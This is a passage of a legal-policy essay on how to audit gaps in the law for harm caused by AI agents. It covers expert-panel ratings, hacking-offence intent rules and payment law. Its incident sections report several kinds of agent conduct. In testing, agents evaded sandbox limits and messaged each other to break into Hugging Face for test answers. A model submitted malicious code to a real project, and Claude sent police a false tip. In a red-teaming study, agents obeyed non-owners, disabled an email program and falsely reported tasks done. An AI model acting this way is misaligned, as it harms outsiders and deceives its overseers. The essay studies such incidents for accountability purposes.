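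Archives of AI policy, such as Georgetown University's AGORA, collect documents that deal specifically with AI. They are useful for comparing AI laws, but an inventory based only on them would leave out negligence, contract and most consumer law, and so would greatly overstate the number of gaps.

### Why a filled cell can mislead

An inventory entry shows that a law deals with a type of harm, but not that the law will work when an agent causes it. Before June 2026, an auditor who listed "unauthorised access to government health data" could easily have matched it to an Australian statute, because accessing restricted data without permission was already a crime. But the offence requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and when an agent breaks in there may be no such person. The proposal to punish companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct would deal with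 this directly, because prosecutors could examine the company's precautions instead of looking for a person with the required intent and knowledge.

A statute can also sound broader than it is. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Bill, which was before the Senate in November 2026, is one of the government's main responses to AI harm. But the provisions listed in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) mostly concern seriously harmful material and conduct online, protections for children, and tools such as age checks. They may do little to help a company whose supplier's AI agent deletes its records. An auditor who lists the bill as covering "harm from AI" will overstate what the law covers.

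Instead of just ticking each cell, the auditor can record who must obey the rule, what someone has to prove, and what the regulator can do before and after the harm. It also helps to list missing powers separately. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

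Even a suitable power does little good if the regulator has no time to use it. The Treasury concedes that compulsory recalls take so much work that they are likely to be effective only in the most serious cases. DIGI, which represents technology companies in Australia, told the Commission that regulators need resources even to work out how far existing laws already cover AI. Suppose a regulator has ten investigators who can each handle 20 cases a year, and it receives 2,000 credible complaints about agents in that time. It can investigate only one in ten. An inventory could record staffing, capacity and complaint numbers beside each power, along with how often the regulator has used it.

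## Asking experts to score the law's coverage

An inventory can show that a regulator has the right power and ten investigators, but someone still has to judge whether that is enough. One option is to ask a panel:

1. The organisers define a few threats and describe what each might look like.
2. They recruit people with relevant expertise.
3. Each expert rates how well current measures deal with each threat, how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do.
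4. The organisers report the median (the middle answer) and how widely opinions varied.

A panel of experts can score how well the law covers threats that no court has considered and no statute mentions, but an expert can rate the law as inadequate without naming a missing rule.

The Australian charity Good Ancestors used a panel of 64 experts for its AI Legislation Stress Test, published in August 2025 in response to the government's interest in gap analysis. Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, and the test followed the method of the UK's, which compares dangers as different as pandemics and attacks on infrastructure by their likelihood and impact.

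### Five threats and three questions

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, defines the five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions.** An agent tries to do what its user wants but does it badly. Asked to check that a system is secure, for example, it makes up the test results.
- **Unauthorised agent actions.** An agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority. Asked for market research, it breaks into confidential databases.
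- **Open-weight misuse.** Someone downloads a model that its developer has released publicly, removes the safeguards and uses it to do harm.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities.** A model gives people specialised help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system escapes human control, for instance by copying or improving itself.

The first two threats overlap. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes. Good Ancestors treats this as an unreliable action, but the agent also lacked permission, so another expert might call it unauthorised.

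For each threat, the experts rated the adequacy of current government measures, the likelihood of at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and the severity of the harm if it happened. They used this scale:

| Severity | Deaths | Or economic cost (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under 20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | 20–200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | 200 million–2 billion |
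| Severe | 201–1,000 | 2–20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 20 billion |

These thresholds suit national emergencies. An $800,000 loss like Z's in the Alice case would count as limited, and if each victim lost A$10,000, there would have to be 2,000 victims for the harm to count as moderate. The likelihood and severity ratings are therefore little help in assessing the smaller losses that lawyers usually discuss.

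The scale also equates deaths with financial losses at different rates. Nine deaths get the same severity rating as a loss of A$20 million, or about A$2.2 million per death, while 1,000 deaths get the same rating as a loss of A$20 billion, or A$20 million per death. Two experts who both choose "catastrophic" may be imagining very different events.

### What the panel thought

| Threat | Government measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Significant or worse harm if it happens |
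|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

All the percentages in the table are shares of experts. "Likely" means that an expert put the chance at 55% or more, so the 18% for loss of control is the share of experts who thought it at least that probable. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives the panel's estimate of the probability itself as 10–20% for loss of control and 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities. The harm from such access was rated "severe" if it happens, and the experts made that threat their top policy priority.

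Loss of control had the worst score for government measures and the highest expected severity. More than half of the experts (54%) thought it would be catastrophic, compared with 9% for unauthorised agent actions.

In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), 80% of the experts rated government measures on unauthorised agent actions inadequate, 9% moderately adequate and 11% adequate. If all 64 experts answered, those shares are 51, six and seven people. For the other agent threat, 78% chose "inadequate", which would be only one person fewer, so the results do not show which threat the government handles worse.

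### Did the design produce the result?

The sponsor already had a view on AI law before it asked the experts. Greg Sadler, the Stress Test's lead author, runs Good Ancestors and coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign whose open letter features in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the campaign scored political parties for the 2025 federal election on whether they supported an Australian AI Act and a safety institute. The Stress Test then concluded that Australia needed an AI Act.

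The organisers describe the 64 as experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law, from universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither the press release nor the summary in the submission explains how they recruited the experts or how many were lawyers. The number of lawyers matters because someone who studies AI models may know what an agent could do to a hospital without knowing whether the hospital could sue.

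Biased recruitment would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. If 38 of the 64 experts were committed supporters of an AI Act who would have called the measures against unauthorised agent actions inadequate whatever the evidence, the other 26 would have split evenly. Biased recruitment could easily have turned a narrow majority into 80%, but it probably did not create the majority by itself.

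A bigger problem for a coverage audit is that the experts rated "government measures", which can include guidance, funding, technical staff and diplomacy as well as law. The press release nevertheless described them as finding "current laws inadequate". An expert who thinks negligence law would compensate every victim, but that no agency understands AI agents, could reasonably have chosen "inadequate". The survey therefore does not show that 80% of the experts saw a gap in the law.

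The authors draw more moderate conclusions than the headline suggests. They accept that existing regulators have most AI risks under control and that the medicines and aviation regulators are best placed to deal with AI in their industries. But they object that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. They have also offered their definitions, scenarios and method to regulators and security agencies, who could repeat the survey with a panel they choose themselves. The offer is a good answer to doubts about the sponsor, but it doesn't solve the problem with the wording.

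The ratings are also out of date. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Australia was about to launch an AI Safety Institute. Ministers have since announced plans for a regulator.

### Why were the lawyers less gloomy?

The Australian law firm Mallesons advises in *Agentic AI* that organisations will "in many cases" be liable for what their agents do, citing consumer law, contract, privacy and negligence. Most of the Singapore lawyers also thought judges could handle many of the cases. But four-fifths of the panel thought government measures against unauthorised agent actions were inadequate.

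The lawyers and the panel can both be right, because the lawyers mainly asked who pays after an agent does damage, while the panel was free to consider whether anyone could prevent it. One gap in prevention, which Good Ancestors points out, is that no Australian rule requires developers to check their models for dangerous knowledge or forbids them to release a model that has it.

The panel's ratings were also lower because the organisers chose threats that cut across industries, where a system of specialised regulators is weakest. The panel would probably have rated the government higher if it had also considered faulty medical devices and misleading chatbots.

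The two groups may also have been considering different AI systems. The panel had to look five years ahead, while lawyers who work through a case usually assume an agent like today's. In its 2024 submission to the Australian Treasury, Good Ancestors argued that policymakers should judge the law against the AI systems they expect in coming years. This is sensible if new laws take years to pass, but it makes the ratings depend on forecasts about AI as well as knowledge of government.

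Scoring the law's coverage takes less work than deciding a case. A lawyer deciding a case who suspects that the person harmed has no claim must check negligence, contract and product liability before saying so, and may find a partial remedy along the way. A panel member can score on instinct, so the lawyers' answers are more reliable on liability, though not on regulators' powers.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, told the Productivity Commission that it supported a gap analysis because existing laws might be inadequate. Good Ancestors raises the problem of the missing mental element in hacking cases.

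### A larger panel that could change its mind

When two experts give different ratings in a single survey, it is hard to tell whether they disagree or have understood the question differently. The Delphi method deals with this by asking more than once. Experts answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and the experts can revise their ratings.

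Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They are more open than Good Ancestors about how they recruited people, which was through a database of experts, nominations by participants, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two routes, 163 took part. They acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do.

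The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gives 10 points to negligible, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 20 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, their average severity is 3.2 and their estimated chance of catastrophe is 20%.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are.

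| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Under this scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and companies, they gave five risks a chance that high, but put none below 5%.

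A 21.5% chance of catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or very serious damage to things like democracy, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. Dividing the losses by the deaths gives only $100,000 per death, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

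The Delphi study does not independently confirm the Stress Test, mainly because its experts rated risks and never assessed legal coverage. One of the 24 risks, "governance failure", includes inadequate regulation, but the experts judged how much harm such a failure could do, not whether any particular law has a gap. The two projects also share contributors. Alexander Saeri contributed to the Stress Test, and Sadler is one of the Delphi study's many authors, a large number of whom served on its panel.

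The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and much lower ones to users and bystanders. The ratings combine who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct contributes to the harm, so they don't measure legal liability. An auditor could still use them as one baseline for assessing the law. For example, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that developers of general-purpose models will often owe victims no duty of care. That would point to a gap in English law, because the experts rated these developers among the most responsible.

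### Using severity to weight an audit

If an audit finds 30 gaps, the Delphi ratings could help the auditor decide which to fix first. The auditor matches each gap to one of the 24 risks and gives more weight to gaps matched to more severe risks. The chance of catastrophe separates the top five risks better than average severity, on which their scores differ by only 0.05.

Suppose lawyers work through ten cases for each of two risks. They find no effective legal response in four of the cases about dangerous capabilities and six of those about false information. False information ranks first by this count, but multiplying each share by the risk's chance of catastrophe reverses the order, with scores of 8.6 for dangerous capabilities and 7.7 for false information. The study's 95% ranges for those chances are 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9–18.1% for false information, so the scores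 could be anywhere from 6.8 to 10.6 and from 5.3 to 10.9, respectively. Because the score ranges overlap so much, the auditor should treat the two risks as equally urgent.

Weighting also counts the law twice. The experts estimated risks under existing practices, which include existing law, so a risk that the law controls well should already have a lower rating. The change between the two scenarios may better show where new rules would help. The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, to 12%, and from misaligned AI by about eight, to 9%. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined a licensing law and another better testing by companies.

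Matching gaps to risks is also awkward because none of the 24 categories is specifically about AI agents. Alice's agent could belong under misaligned AI or dangerous capabilities. The fraud category describes people who use AI to cheat others, so it fits poorly if an agent commits a fraud that no human planned. The ratings concern huge harms, so an auditor who relied on them alone would neglect small losses that affect many people.

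### Asking better questions

Some expert judgements can be checked against later events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Whether government measures were "inadequate" in 2025 can't be checked this way, because the experts who judged them never had to say what would count as adequate.

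A panel could avoid much of this trouble by asking separate questions about each kind of gap in a specific case. For the hospital agent that cancels orders, the organisers could ask whether any official may lawfully delay its release, whether an injured patient would have a claim, and whether the patient could afford to bring it. Lawyers could check the first two answers against statutes and court decisions. The experts could then use the Delphi rounds to debate the third answer and how much harm a gap would do.

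For some questions, data would be better than expert opinions. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using standard indicators to assess how well a society could withstand the risks of advanced AI. The staffing and complaint figures from an inventory could serve as such indicators, and using them would not require a new panel each year.

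## Using real incidents and lawsuits as tests

By late 2026, agents had caused enough incidents for auditors to work from real events, rather than imagine what agents might do as a panel must. In the retrospective method, the auditor takes something an agent did, supposes that a person did it, and looks up which laws that person would have broken. The auditor then asks whom prosecutors could charge or victims could sue, and compares the answer with what happened.

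If a person would have committed a crime by doing what the agent did, but nobody connected with the agent committed one, there may be a liability gap. A lack of prosecutions is weaker evidence, since prosecutors also decline cases when the harm was small or the evidence was poor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work separately. They got around both restrictions and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to a legal complaint described in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking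 again* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI says no human directed the attack, which didn't improve the agents' scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that and continued, a prosecutor would have had most of the evidence needed to prove the case. But only a person's state of mind counts under the law, so the auditor has to find a person who intended the break-in.

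### What the hacking laws require

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and its British counterpart is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table compares the mental elements of their main offences.

| Offence | What a person must have intended or known | Is recklessness ever enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US: obtaining information | Intended to access the computer without authorisation | No |
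| US: damaging a computer by sending code or commands | Knowingly sent them and intended the damage | No |
| US: causing damage after a break-in | Intended to access the computer without authorisation | Only for the damage |
| UK: unauthorised access | Intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised | No |
| UK: impairing a computer | Knew the act was unauthorised | Only for the impairment |

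Congress deliberately made the US intent requirement strict. In 1986 it changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, so that people who accessed someone else's files by accident would not be criminals. An OpenAI researcher who started a test with no idea that the agents would leave it is even less like the hackers Congress was targeting than those people are.

The British Act covers the use of an agent better than the CFAA does. Its access offence applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" with the necessary intent, which describes starting an agent quite well. The intent doesn't have to be directed at a particular computer, so a person who sent an agent to break into whatever servers it could find would be guilty even if they had never heard of Hugging Face. Under the CFAA, a defendant has more room to argue that starting an agent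 does not amount to "accessing" every computer it reaches.

Neither law fits what OpenAI has described. Its staff wanted the agents to break into software, but the intended targets were part of OpenAI's own test, and a company may attack its own systems. The staff did not intend the unauthorised access that resulted.

### Would recklessness or suspicion be enough?

Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Some evidence supports this. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. Heavy agent activity then caused an outage on 4 July. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. *OpenAI saw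 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

But even if Hawley is right, recklessness about whether agents will escape is not an offence under either law. Recklessness matters only after prosecutors have shown that someone intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, and then only for the damage that followed.

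Prosecutors could try to prove knowledge indirectly. US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule might cover a manager who suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and told staff not to check the logs. In OpenAI's account, however, one team had noticed a warning sign and another team didn't understand it. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Courts are much more reluctant to attribute to a company an intention that no single employee had.

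A company that found out what its agents were doing and let them continue for a week to protect an expensive experiment would be in a far worse position than OpenAI. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a company broke the CFAA by using automated software to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. OpenAI says it began stopping the tests on 19 July, when it detected the activity, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

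English law is tougher on physical damage than on damage to data. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person who recklessly damages someone else's property commits a crime, but changing a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the machine's physical condition. If a company recklessly released an agent that wrecked a factory's pumps, prosecutors could use this offence. If the agent erased the factory's records instead, they would probably have to use the Computer Misuse Act and find someone who knew the erasure was unauthorised.

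Stanciuc reports Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable. The warning is largely right about hacking offences, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good example. But it is too strong as a claim about all liability, because several kinds of civil claim don't require anyone to have intended the attack.

### The civil cases against OpenAI

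Most of the official response has come from US states. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote in a letter that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They called on OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California followed with its own on 30 September, but none of these steps was a criminal charge.

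The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI had broken California's anti-hacking law. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, not damages. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

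LASST relies partly on AB 316, which bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But California's anti-hacking law also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and AB 316 doesn't establish that knowledge. LASST could try to prove that people at OpenAI knew, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint alleges this. It could also try to persuade the court to treat the agents' acts as the company's own. This second argument would give victims a claim close to vicarious liability against an employer, but the court would have to attribute a state of mind to OpenAI as well as an act.

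California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. These claims are easier to prove because neither requires evidence that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety.

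OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. This reply could help OpenAI show its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes the harm look more foreseeable. US courts also don't treat normal practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company was liable for lacking working radios even though few of its competitors had them.

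California is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a violation, the total would be $3.5 million. Neither sum would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

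### Could Hugging Face win in negligence?

Hugging Face is the most obvious claimant. The warnings in May and July would help it show that the harm was foreseeable. On breach, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards the company uses in production would have identified the incident as unsafe. OpenAI could answer that it removed safeguards because it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to. That justifies letting the models attempt attacks, but it doesn't explain why monitoring was so loose that nobody noticed the incident for more than a week.

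If a court agreed, the incident would belong in case 5 of the eight-case table, where nobody intended the harm but it was foreseeable and someone was careless. Existing law would have no liability gap in that case.

Hugging Face's main difficulty in a negligence claim would be the type of loss, because California courts, like English ones, generally don't compensate purely financial loss. It might therefore have to show damage to its systems or data, not just weeks of expensive investigation. The CFAA lets victims sue for some losses, but they must prove the same intent a prosecutor would have to prove, and the Act expressly rules out claims for negligent software design.

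Hugging Face is not a party to the LASST case. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack in an announcement that included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for OpenAI's collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence. The victim with the best claim may have little reason to sue, in which case no court will rule on whether the claim was good.

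### Malicious code that a developer refused

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without permission. This happened in ten of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge given to several models, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

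The developer refused the code, and the Institute found no real-world harm (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). Negligence requires damage, so the developer would have no claim. A human who tried to plant malicious code in someone else's project could still be charged with attempting a computer misuse offence. But an attempt requires intent, so when an agent does the same thing, nobody can be charged unless a person meant the code to reach the project. An auditor can find this difference by comparing the agent with a human, but would miss it by counting losses.

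The comparison depends on what the imagined human believed. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which it mistakenly connected Claude to the internet during cyber security tests, although Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A human tester who honestly believed those instructions would not know the access was unauthorised and would probably be innocent. An auditor would have to read Mythos 5's instructions to know whether a human in its place would have the same excuse.

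The Institute rechecked about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour and promised live monitoring and tighter network controls. If the developer had accepted the code and lost money, the likely defendants would have been the Institute, which set up the test, and Anthropic, which trained the model. The Institute would probably have been in a weaker legal position than Anthropic because it controlled the internet connection.

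### A false tip to the police

In the Philadelphia case, which involved no hacking, Claude sent the city's police a message on 18 July through a website about unsolved murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" but had none (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic took over two months to discover the message, which doesn't seem to have diverted police resources (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*).

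A Pennsylvania law fits this conduct almost exactly. It makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that you have none. A person who typed the same message for fun could be convicted, whether or not a detective ever read it. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, so nobody there could have known it was false.

Civil law doesn't help either. If detectives had spent a month on a false lead, a careless company might owe compensation, though the city would have to establish that it can recover the cost of police work. In this case there was almost no loss to compensate. The case is therefore a better example of Weil's point than the Hugging Face attack, because a human who did the same thing could have committed a crime, while the company behind the agent probably committed neither a crime nor a civil wrong.

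Whether that is a defect depends on the baseline. Few people would want a criminal trial over one useless tip. But the offence exists partly because police don't have the resources to sort through many such messages, and agents could send thousands in a night. Requiring companies to detect and report this behaviour would do more to address that problem than a prosecution for lying. The White House has since told AI companies to report incidents and fix the harm.

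### Failures that researchers provoked

Auditors can also use failures that researchers caused on purpose as tests. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual computer and an email account, and could chat with people and sometimes with other agents. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

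The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, or disclosed sensitive information. One agent was supposed to keep an email confidential but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

Many of these failures are easier for the law to handle than the Hugging Face attack, because a human intended them. If a stranger persuades an agent to hand over its owner's files, the stranger meant to get them and probably knew that the owner hadn't agreed. The British access offence seems to fit, since the stranger caused a computer to do something to reach someone else's data. It shouldn't make much difference that the owner's software cooperated.

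It is less clear who else should answer for such a failure. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, not of the agents. They point out that the owner shapes what an agent does through instructions and permissions, and the company that supplies the model shapes it through training. They leave open how to divide the blame and call on lawyers and policymakers to work on it.

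The description of the agents' abilities suggests how an owner might have been careless. The agents could do tasks such as sending email without help, but didn't reliably recognise when they should hand over to a human. An owner who gives an agent like this unlimited access, lets strangers talk to it and relies on it to ask for help is taking an obvious risk.

The experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Twenty people were trying to break the agents, which had far more freedom than a sensible business would allow, and one success was enough for a case study. Some attempts failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

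### What incidents leave out

Auditors can use only the incidents they hear about. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. The undisclosed incidents may differ from the disclosed ones, because a company has more reason to publish incidents that other people have already noticed.

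Companies may not know about all their incidents either. The false tip went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic looked through 9.2 million transcripts a second time to check for incidents like its four misconfigured tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute can at least search their records. If a plumber's booking agent harasses a competitor's website over a weekend, the plumber may never find out, and the competitor may not know who is responsible. The well-documented cases therefore come mostly from laboratory tests, though people will use most agents outside laboratories.

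Publishing an incident can also expose a company to legal risk. OpenAI's detailed account of the warning signs is useful to anyone who wants to prove that the company was careless. If only candid companies get sued, the record of incidents will get worse. California's complaint gives companies a reason to disclose by treating the alleged secrecy as part of the wrong.

Private settlements can lead an auditor to report a gap where none exists. If Hugging Face had privately accepted $2 million from OpenAI, the law would have worked well for the victim, but the auditor would see no claim. Someone who reads only about successful lawsuits will miss real gaps, because victims with small losses or unidentifiable attackers never reach a court. The two lawsuits over Hugging Face are so far little evidence of how judges will treat agents, since a complaint contains only one side's view of the facts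 and the law.

Real incidents don't include the worst harms, because those haven't happened. Suppose 80 incidents have occurred without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent chance of causing one. That record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to about 3.7% per incident. The real uncertainty is larger, because the next 80 incidents will involve more capable agents. To test how the law would treat an agent that shuts down a hospital network or empties thousands of bank accounts, an auditor has to go back to invented cases, though real incidents can make them more realistic.

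## Unauthorised transactions: when an agent spends money it was not told to spend

Suppose a user in the United States tells an AI agent to book a flight for at most $400. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,900, using debit card details the user saved in its settings. US airlines generally have to let passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, but only if they booked at least a week before departure. This flight leaves in five days, so somebody has to bear the extra $1,500.

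Unlike the Alice case, this one harms no strangers, and the user has dealt with all the relevant parties (the bank, the airline and the agent's provider). But different law governs each of these relationships, and the $400 limit matters much more in some than in others.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect US consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses no more than $50. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

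- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, if the consumer gave someone the means of access to the account, such as a card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. The regulation's official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave.

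The user therefore seems to have no claim against the bank, because they gave the agent the card details, even though it had no authority to spend $1,900. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls this question "largely settled". According to Goodwin, anyone who shares account credentials with a person or an AI is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the bank had notice that the user had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

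The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, is less sure how the rules apply to agents. One reason for doubt is the word "person", since an AI agent is not one. But the bank owes this user no refund either way. If the agent is a mere tool, the user initiated the transfer with it, and if the provider initiated the transfer, the user had given the provider access. The bank can also argue that the ticket is a benefit to the user.

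Banks must correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones, as the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out. This duty probably doesn't help the customer either, because the bank sent exactly the amount the agent approved.

Credit cards fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, where the test is whether whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal. A user who saves a card with an agent and sends it shopping has probably created that impression, so the result is likely to be the same.

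Because of the exception, someone who cancels an agent's subscription but doesn't tell the bank could also have to bear the cost of a payment the agent makes the next day.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation E, could clear up much of this uncertainty. But Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

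### Consent to a task or to a price

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment provider. If the same user lived in London or Paris, the outcome could depend on which act a court treated as consent. The user probably consented to the $1,900 payment if that act was the agent's use of the saved card, but not if it was the instruction to spend at most $400. Coyle (2026) notes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that AI buyers challenge legal frameworks built around human decision-makers.

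Whether a payment was authorised matters because providers must refund unauthorised payments unless they can prove that the customer acted deceptively or was grossly negligent about security, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A bank might argue that giving card details to an agent was grossly negligent. That argument will get weaker as banks start to support agent payments.

European law also has a safeguard that could have stopped the purchase. For most online payments, the bank must check the payer's identity in two ways and show them the amount and the payee. If the user's phone displayed "$1,900" and they tapped "approve", they consented to the payment. But people want agents that can book while they sleep, and if they approve payments in advance, nobody checks the price before the agent pays.

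A less familiar rule fits the flight well. When a payment goes through the seller, as card payments do, the payer can reclaim even an authorised payment within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. "At most $400" is not an exact amount, and $1,900 is far more than this user expected. The bank would reply that the real authorisation was the agent's click on a price of exactly $1,900, so this claim also depends on which act counts as consent.

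Freshfields (2026) found no guidance from UK regulators on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests that regulators might borrow from the rules on push-payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sender's bank usually refunds the victim, up to £85,000, and the recipient's bank pays half of the refund. That model suits scams better than overspending, because if an agent overspent by £1,500 at a real airline, the airline's bank would owe £750 for a sale it had no reason to suspect.

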